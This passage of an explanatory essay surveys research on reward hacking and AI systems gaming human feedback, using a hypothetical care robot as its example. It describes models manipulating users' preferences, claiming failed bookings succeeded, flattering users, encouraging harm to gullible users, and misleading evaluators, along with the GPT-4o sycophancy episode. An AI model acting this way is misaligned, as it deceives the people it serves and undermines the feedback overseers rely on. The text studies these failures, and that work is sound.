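Ordinary diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if, among other things, utility and resource cost are each the sum of separate contributions from each attribute, and each further gain in an attribute brings less utility per unit of resources than the last. For example, a second hour of physiotherapy takes as long as the first but helps the client less.

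Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the loss with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best balance gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and nothing for the others, a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

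The theorem describes the eventual outcome but doesn't establish how soon it happens. A home-care robot with no access to the client's bank account can't run down her savings, however long it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument using a different model, in which an agent chooses among very many possible outcomes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the result as catastrophic performance with high probability. For an ordinary household robot, the more useful lesson is that early improvement doesn't mean later optimisation will be safe.

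Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the robot to leave all the omitted attributes exactly as it found them, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective as conditions change, for example by adding savings to it once they start to shrink. This works only if she can see them shrink, and a robot that reads her the bank statements could hide that from her.

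### What a safe score would require

A less demanding hope is that a score might leave things out and still never point the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea exact. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of a policy π on the measure the system optimises, and J₂(π) its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

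J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A system could switch from policy π to policy π′ and increase its measured reward while decreasing the true reward. If no two available policies allow this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she pays it 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair of payment and worth is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no set of rooms earns it more than another while being worth less to her. If she pays only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to her.

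Such omissions are no longer safe once the robot may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For example, suppose robot A sorts the client's tablets correctly and robot B mixes them up. She never notices the difference, and both bring her hot tea, so they get the same harm score. If robot A then serves cold tea on one day in a thousand, it gets a worse harm score than B, though its client is much safer. Any score that treats two policies as equal when one does more harm can misrank policies in this way. The problem remains even if only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered.

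On this definition, a harm score that misses anything is almost certain to be hackable. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable score will not necessarily be hacked. A score can count as hackable because of policies that training would never find. It can also count as hackable for the harmless reason that some policy with a poor score would be excellent for people, such as one in which a dishwashing robot solves climate change. If a system can choose from only a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable measures always exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the optimisation. They also recommend checking a policy learned from such rewards before anyone deploys it.

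*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a later, less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a measure that correlates with true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Reward hacking occurs if the best policy by that measure has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the client's previous carer left true harm at 6 and the Sunday score tracked it well. In the effort model, the robot with k at 1.25 leaves true harm at 10, so it is hacking. The robot with diminishing returns leaves it at 5, so it isn't hacking by this definition. The client is better off than before, even though her reported harm of 1.1 is far too low. This definition may be the right one for deciding whether to keep the robot, but finding out how much harm the robot does requires a more accurate score.

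### What happens in training

Gao and colleagues measured how a learned score loses accuracy as a system optimises against it. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large preference model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller preference models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

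One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured the distance d between the original and the optimised model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold reward R followed these curves:

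best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold reward rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, losing all its improvement by α/β, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data postponed or reduced the decline. Gao and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to regressional failure and the eventual decline mostly to extremal failure.

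These experiments are dated, since they used models of the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still build on them. They also omit the failure that matters most for a report-based criterion, which is that the evaluator's verdicts may themselves be wrong about the harm. The gold model was fixed, so there was nobody to persuade, and the curve measures the gap between a proxy and that model's verdicts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose options that only appear to match what they want. They also thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might no longer hold if later systems became capable of them.

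*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without building a separate preference model, so skipping the explicit score doesn't prevent the decline. GPT-4 judged the answers in those tests.

But a flawed score need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The paper also notes that if every client understates her harm by exactly 2 points, the error is harmless because the scores still rank the robots correctly. Errors cause trouble when they favour some behaviours over others, as they do when a robot can cause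 the errors.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their formula, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The dependence on M held up in their experiments, even when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. But they too used a model as the gold standard and left tests with real people to future work.

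Developers can also collect fresh ratings and retrain the preference model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of this add βd·log k to the final reward (k here is the number of rounds and is unrelated to persuasion). Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time. Fresh ratings can correct a proxy that no longer matches the client's answers. But if the robot has already convinced her that bruises are normal, a proxy retrained on her fresh answers will treat them as normal too.

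*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a proxy reward, then checked the reward against correct answers rather than another model's opinion. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, so someone judging them by appearance would have thought the model had improved. The experiment tested only one model in one field, with one badly chosen reward, but the drop in accuracy is too large to put down to chance.

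### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have used people's ratings for decades, and some studies compare those ratings with what happened to the people who gave them. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors in a national survey. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent about 9% more on health care. In the part of the sample with death records, their risk of dying was 26% higher.

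One explanation is that some doctors please patients by giving them the tests and drugs they ask for, some of which do harm. Illness could also explain the pattern, because very sick people see their doctors often, may come to value them more and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' reported health and chronic diseases, and the link with mortality grew stronger when they excluded the sickest. But they could adjust only for differences that the survey recorded, and two people with the same diagnosis can be ill to very different degrees. The study gives reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of good care, but it can't establish that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, and it didn't test whether doctors were trying to raise their ratings.

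Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, based part of its payments to hospitals on a survey that asked patients how often staff had controlled their pain well. Critics argued that this encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids. In 2016, the agency that runs Medicare decided to remove the pain questions from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 financial year. It said that it knew of no study linking the scores to opioid prescribing and was acting out of caution. Its decision shows concern about gaming but isn't evidence that hospitals gamed the score.

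The critics' worry is still instructive, because a patient who had received too many opioids could have answered the survey truthfully. The drugs relieve pain, and dependence may only appear after the patient has returned the form. A hospital could therefore raise its rating by overprescribing, without misleading anyone about how the stay had felt. But removing the questions also takes away a reason for hospitals to treat pain that staff might otherwise ignore.

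Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, could better rule out hidden differences between the people giving the ratings, because the US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Students in a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, whichever professor they have. They must also take more advanced courses later, so Carrell and West could see how well the first course had prepared them. Their data covered 10,534 students who entered between 2000 and 2007.

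Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later courses than students who had started with other professors. Students of more experienced and better qualified professors tended to do worse in the introductory course and better in later ones. Students were assigned to professors at random, so it's unlikely that the popular professors simply had weaker students. Carrell and West suggest that some professors teach closely to the exam, while others teach a deeper understanding that helps students in later courses.

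The study comes from one military academy, and later grades are only one measure of what a student has learned. It also doesn't show that the popular professors were chasing ratings, since they may have sincerely believed in their methods. The students had no reason to lie, and nobody had hidden anything from them. They rated the teaching at the end of the first course, when they knew how it had felt and how they were doing but couldn't yet know how they would cope with the next course.

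## When is changing a person's preferences the best way to lower the score?

In the effort model, a unit of influence lowered the client's answer once. Changing what she wants, or the standard she judges by, can lower every answer she gives from then on, but it may also annoy her at first and raise her answers. Whether it is the robot's best strategy therefore depends on the period its training covers as well as on its persuasive skill. If the robot is trained on this Sunday's answer alone, it may do best to leave her as she is, but if it is trained on a year of answers, it may do best to change her.

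### A model in which the evaluator can change

Most reinforcement learning assumes that what people want stays fixed. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of states of the world, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this model to people whose evaluations change. They added a set of cognitive states. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

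T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process specifies the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a.

θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the robot would change θ by hiding the pharmacy's letter, teaching the client to put up with bruises or putting a sedative in her tea. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call a mere change of belief a change in what someone wants. But they point out that current methods for learning people's preferences mix the two, so a system trained with those methods would too.

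The same week can now have two scores. Before the robot's lessons about bruises, the client would give a week of rough lifting a 4, and after them she would give it a 1. The designer has to decide which answer counts. One natural choice is to score each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment and add up the results:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

Here θ₀ is her cognitive state at the first step, θ₁ her state at the second, and so on. H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks already optimise something close to it, because each click reflects the user's state when she clicks. The Sunday question works similarly. Real-time reward also seems fair, since the person living through a moment is the one who judges it. Designers could instead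 use her first or last evaluation throughout, but those choices also have problems.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate real-time reward with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to normal. In his normal state, he values the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values the content at 100 and being left alone at −100.

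The normal Bob judges the first piece of content, so it earns −100. The conspiracy theorist judges every later piece, so each of those earns 100. Over H steps, showing him the content every time earns 100(H − 1) − 100, and doing nothing earns 10H:

| Steps | Do nothing | Show the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob gives a better total from the third step on. But the normal Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. Three steps of it are worth −300 by his standard and 300 by the conspiracy theorist's. The table's total of 100 matches neither standard because it adds one score from the normal Bob to two from the conspiracy theorist.

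A defender of real-time reward might argue that, if the numbers are right, the influence may have benefited Bob overall, because he has one bad moment and then a long run of good ones. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's evaluations over time and compare those of his different selves on one scale, and that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. They add that if Bob could anticipate the calculation, his normal self would have to value the first piece of content at less than −4,580 to prevent the influence over 52 steps. His conspiracy-theorist self could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

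In another of their examples, the two selves agree, but maximizing real-time reward still goes against what both want. A person's original self values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self values them at 25 and 20, so both would rather the system did nothing. But the changed self gives higher numbers to everything, so the system gets more reward by changing her and keeping her that way until the last step. The robot could similarly lower its harm score by making its client more stoical. She might still object to being changed, but rate the harm as a 2 instead of a 6.

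### The robot's bad week

The care robot does better when its client enters lower numbers. Suppose its rough lifting leaves bruises and she enters a 4 every Sunday. The robot could spend a week lecturing her that bruises are normal for people who want to live at home. She finds this insulting and enters a 9 that Sunday. But the lectures persuade her, and from then on she enters a 1, although the robot lifts her as roughly as before.

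Over two weeks, her answers add up to 8 if the robot leaves her standard alone and 10 if it lectures her. Over three weeks, the totals are 12 and 11, so lecturing gives the lower score. Over a year, they are 208 and 60. By her original standard, the year with the lectures would have scored 213, slightly worse than the 208 without them.

The Sunday scale makes it harder for her to protect herself than it was for Bob. She would have to enter more than 157 in the first week for the lectures to raise the robot's score over a year, but the screen accepts nothing above 10. Her later answers can therefore outweigh her objection to the robot's attempt to change her, however strongly she objects.

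The example also assumes she judges the first week by her old standard. If the robot starts on Monday and has persuaded her by Saturday, she may judge that week by her new standard. There would then be no bad week, and the influence would lower the score immediately.

### What counts as an influence incentive

To say that a system influenced someone, we have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a policy of doing nothing, π_noop. Let ξ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of those sequences:

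P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop. If even one optimal policy leaves them to develop as they would have anyway, there is no incentive in this sense, though the system might still choose a policy that changes them.

It's hard to say what doing nothing means for a care robot. If it stands still, the client stays in bed. The designer might use a human carer as the baseline, or no carer at all. Suppose the client would have become lonely and resigned without the robot, and its company keeps her lively and critical. The robot has influenced her compared with having no carer, but it may not have compared with having a cheerful human carer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest more caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define.

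Their definition also includes side effects. If the fastest way to cook puts the client off her food, and every best policy cooks that way, the objective creates an influence incentive even though her loss of appetite earns the robot nothing. Other researchers use "incentive" only when the change itself brings in reward. The broader definition makes sense if you want to know whether a system will change people, but it can't show that the system gains from changing them.

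The definition also doesn't separate bad influence from good. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. All four values are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob, and no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. Even Diana's case is disputable, since she may have good reasons to want an evening on the sofa.

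The same is true of the care robot. Suppose it persuades the client to do her physiotherapy. The first week leaves her sore and cross, and she enters a 9. After that, she stops counting soreness as an injury and enters a 1 every week. The score is the same as in the case of the lectures about bruises. An outsider could tell the cases apart by checking whether she can now get out of her chair and whether she still has bruises, but the score includes neither fact. If the change is only in what she wants from life, such as whether she still hopes to travel, an outsider may have nothing comparable to check. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to examine what a system does to people, but it isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

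### When influence wins in the long run

The Bob example depends on its numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a simple class of cases. The person has only two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance. The system can move her to θ_new only by taking a particular influence action in a state of the world it can reach, and she can't change back.

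Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an unlimited future, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state of the world and s* the state just after the influence. The theorem requires some policy π such that, for some positive ε:

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

The maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence her. If the condition holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

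In words, the system compares its average reward from the changed person with the best average it could earn from the person as she is. If the changed person would yield even slightly more, changing her earns more in total over a long enough horizon. The proof works because the reward lost in changing her is fixed, while the gain grows with every step. With the lectures, the robot gains 3 points a week. Even if it took ten weeks of 9s to persuade her, the robot would make up for those weeks after another 17.

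The second term matters for harm because it includes everything the robot could achieve through honest care. Suppose the robot could learn to lift her gently, which would bring her answer down to 2 without any lectures. Persuading her and lifting her roughly would still give a lower score over nine weeks or more. But if gentle lifting brought her answer down to 0, persuasion could never do better, because the score can't go any lower. Good enough care therefore removes the incentive to persuade her. However, a woman in her eighties has pains and losses that no carer can prevent, and as long as those keep her honest answer above 0, a robot that can talk her out of minding them has something to gain.

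The theorem's conditions exclude most real people, who have more than two states of mind and often change back. They even exclude Bob, who returns to normal whenever the system leaves him alone, though the arithmetic gives the same result for him. Whether the change lasts matters most. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is therefore better for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for any other. A client who gradually came to resent the robot's lessons might follow this pattern, in which case a robot trained on several years of answers would have less reason to start the lessons. Shortening the horizon can remove some of these incentives, but not all.

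### Changing the feedback instead of the world

Another way to describe the problem is to treat the person's standard as part of the machinery that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "feedback tampering" for cases in which an agent interferes with how people train or update its reward function. Their example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step, the agent receives:

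reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

D should be 1 and K should be −1, but the agent starts with faulty values that reward rocks instead of diamonds. If it visits the square where the user stands, the user sets both numbers correctly. The agent can also step on one square to switch D between −1 and 1, and on another to do the same to K.

An honest agent would visit the user and then collect diamonds. The agent that earns the most reward sets both D and K to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step. The designers would have given it 0 for that result and 1 for the diamond alone. Everitt and colleagues also count walking around the user to keep the faulty reward as tampering.

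The care robot could do both. Its lectures on bruises change the client's settings, and cancelling her appointments with the physiotherapist who teaches her which pains to report would be like walking around the user on the grid. But the user on the grid always knows the right values, and a visit restores them whatever the agent has done. The client fills the roles of both user and settings, so asking her for a correction after the lectures would produce her new standard, and people might disagree about whether her old one was right.

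Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so increases its reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of what causes the reward. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the reward settings to the reward, the agent can't increase its reward by tampering with those settings. If there is such a chain, tampering may increase the reward, but the diagram can't prove that it does, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. Such a chain plainly exists for a robot that talks to the person who scores it, so this method can't rule out tampering there.

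These are all claims about which behaviour would earn the most reward, and a trained system need not pursue its reward. Everitt and colleagues consider only outer alignment, which is about whether the training process rewards the right behaviour, and leave aside inner alignment, which is about the goals the trained system acquires. A robot trained when it could barely hold a conversation may simply have learned to lift people carefully. If the company later gives it a better voice and vocabulary, it may go on lifting people carefully and never look for an easier way to lower their answers.

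This is a good reason not to predict a robot's behaviour from its incentives alone. It's less reassuring if training continues after the upgrade, because each low answer then reinforces whatever the robot did that week. Like the software version that happened to flatter its clients, the robot can develop a habit of influencing her without having a low score as its goal.

### Would a system find the strategy?

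A system also has to try a strategy before training can reinforce it, and the first attempt to influence Bob earns −100. A learner that tried it once and stopped would never see the later gains. Suppose the system takes the influence action at random in 5% of steps. It will take it twice in a row in about one of every 400 pairs of steps, which is often enough for a system with thousands of users. If the influence took ten consecutive attempts to have any effect, the chance would be about one in ten trillion. Random trial and error is therefore likely to find only quick forms of influence, unless each attempt at a slow one brings a small gain of its own. A system that can predict how people will react depends less on chance, because it can work out a long plan before trying it.

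In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a small simulation in which a system recommends political content to simulated users and earns reward when its recommendations succeed. The system used Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience how much future reward each action tends to bring. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their more extreme views succeed more reliably.

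Such a system doesn't need to represent its users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender can't distinguish the two students. But its recommendations can change a user's hidden interests, and those interests affect later clicks, so the system can learn which early recommendations lead to more clicks. The care robot could similarly learn that certain conversations precede low answers.

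*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a second simulation to compare recommenders with different objectives. Each simulated user had a preference vector u, and each item had a vector x. The user got a value of u·x from an item, so items that matched her preferences were worth more to her. Users chose from lists of items, and their preferences shifted in response to what the system showed them. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Another was myopic, optimising only for the next choice. A third was penalised for shifting preferences in ways the researchers didn't consider safe.

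The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one did so to a lesser degree. When users received random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. This ranking is partly built in, because the measure counts the same kind of shift that the penalty discouraged.

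Ordinary engagement figures wouldn't reveal such shifts because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite its users' preferences and still appear to perform well as long as they stayed engaged. Their measure therefore values each chosen item both by the preferences the user has developed under the recommender and by preferences the researchers consider safer, such as those the user started with. A large gap between the two values is a warning sign. A company can't observe what its users would have wanted without its recommender, so it would have to estimate this. In the simulation, a model trained on users' past choices predicted their preference shifts almost as well as the true rules did.

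The simulations only partly answer the objection about discovery. They show that ordinary learning methods can discover how to influence users when those users can be influenced. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, and real people may be harder to influence, or may change in ways that don't benefit a recommender. Real platforms also filter and reorder what their systems select, which could weaken any strategy the systems had learned. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in actual use discover harmful long-term influence.

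## Have AI systems been observed gaming human judgement?

Language models resemble the care robot more closely than the simulated recommenders do, because they have to win approval through conversation. Researchers have trained such models on feedback to see what they learn, and AI companies have published evidence about products in everyday use.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model, to earn thumbs-up ratings. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. Each round of training used ratings of conversations with the latest version of the model.

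Some of the conversations resembled therapy. The users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a model that supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and gave advice on how to do them. Other users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. In both settings the users already wanted support or agreement, so the model didn't have to change anyone's mind.

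The booking setting is more like the robot's concealment of the pharmacy's letter. Users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the model badly when it told them about the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, given the weather, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

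In the last setting, users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

In most of these settings, Llama behaved almost faultlessly at first, but random variation in its replies was enough to lead it to the harmful strategies within a few rounds of training. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the main experiments didn't test slow strategies like the lectures about bruises.

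Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The experiments show what a model can learn from this kind of feedback, but not how a current model with current safety training would respond to it.

### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who talk to a therapist don't want encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and didn't reward such encouragement.

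Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the user descriptions didn't say who was gullible, as long as something else distinguished the gameable users. Treating the two groups differently was the best way to earn good ratings, because each group got what it rewarded.

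Targeting makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Williams and colleagues also tested their trained models on published benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference.

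Relying on paid raters is safer in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply and can use only tricks that work on raters in general. The care robot is the opposite case, because it has information about its client's fears, habits and opinions, and she alone sets its score.

The experiment can't establish that 2% of real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers told the simulated users how to react. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as some small minority of real users would reward it. That seems a modest assumption for agreement and flattery, and for failed bookings, where users give good ratings because they can't see the error. It is a bigger assumption for people who want to stop taking drugs, some of whom would be furious with a chatbot that encouraged them to keep taking them.

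### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety data, including the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. This made little difference, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

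They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A judge can easily recognise a false confirmation, and the user will probably discover it at the airport. A question about the weather is harder to recognise as manipulation, because a considerate travel agent might ask it too. In the effort model, the robot has a reason to switch to another kind of influence if the inspector catches only one.

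The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have removed more of these, but it would still have had to classify borderline replies whose harmfulness people disagree about.

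### Checking answers against the clock

Simulated users can't show whether real people would be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid evaluators on tasks that had known correct answers.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model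 before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model that imitated people's judgements of such answers and arguments, and the other from a model trained on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table compares the evaluators' verdicts before and after this training.

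| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model failed don't distort it. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

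The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness itself, its wrong answers misled people much less often.

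### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and argued that much of the misleading behaviour may come from flaws in the training setup. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll helped to lead the study of simulated users.

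The critics' main objection concerns the reading task. During training, the language model was given only a small part of each story, and in about 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer. When the critics reran the training, the language model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

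The effort model predicts much the same thing. Honest effort barely raised the language model's reward, just as the care robot can't prevent a fall that has already happened. The language model could then raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward, but they provided the full stories, used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was again close to chance, but they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain the original result, although the critics say at one point that it does.

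The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also didn't retrain the model with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, but they argue that the same flaws affect that result. Their case against the programming result is weaker. About 30% of the problems were too long for the model's input limit, and its output limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

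In another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement learning, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check long documents. The second point is partly convincing for report-based criteria, because people often judge harm without the relevant facts. But a developer who wants correct answers wouldn't deliberately train a model on questions about text it can't see. The experiment is good evidence that trained models can mislead attentive people, but much weaker evidence that normal RLHF makes them do so.

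### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this could endanger people's mental health and encourage risky behaviour. Its account doesn't include a measure of how many users were harmed.

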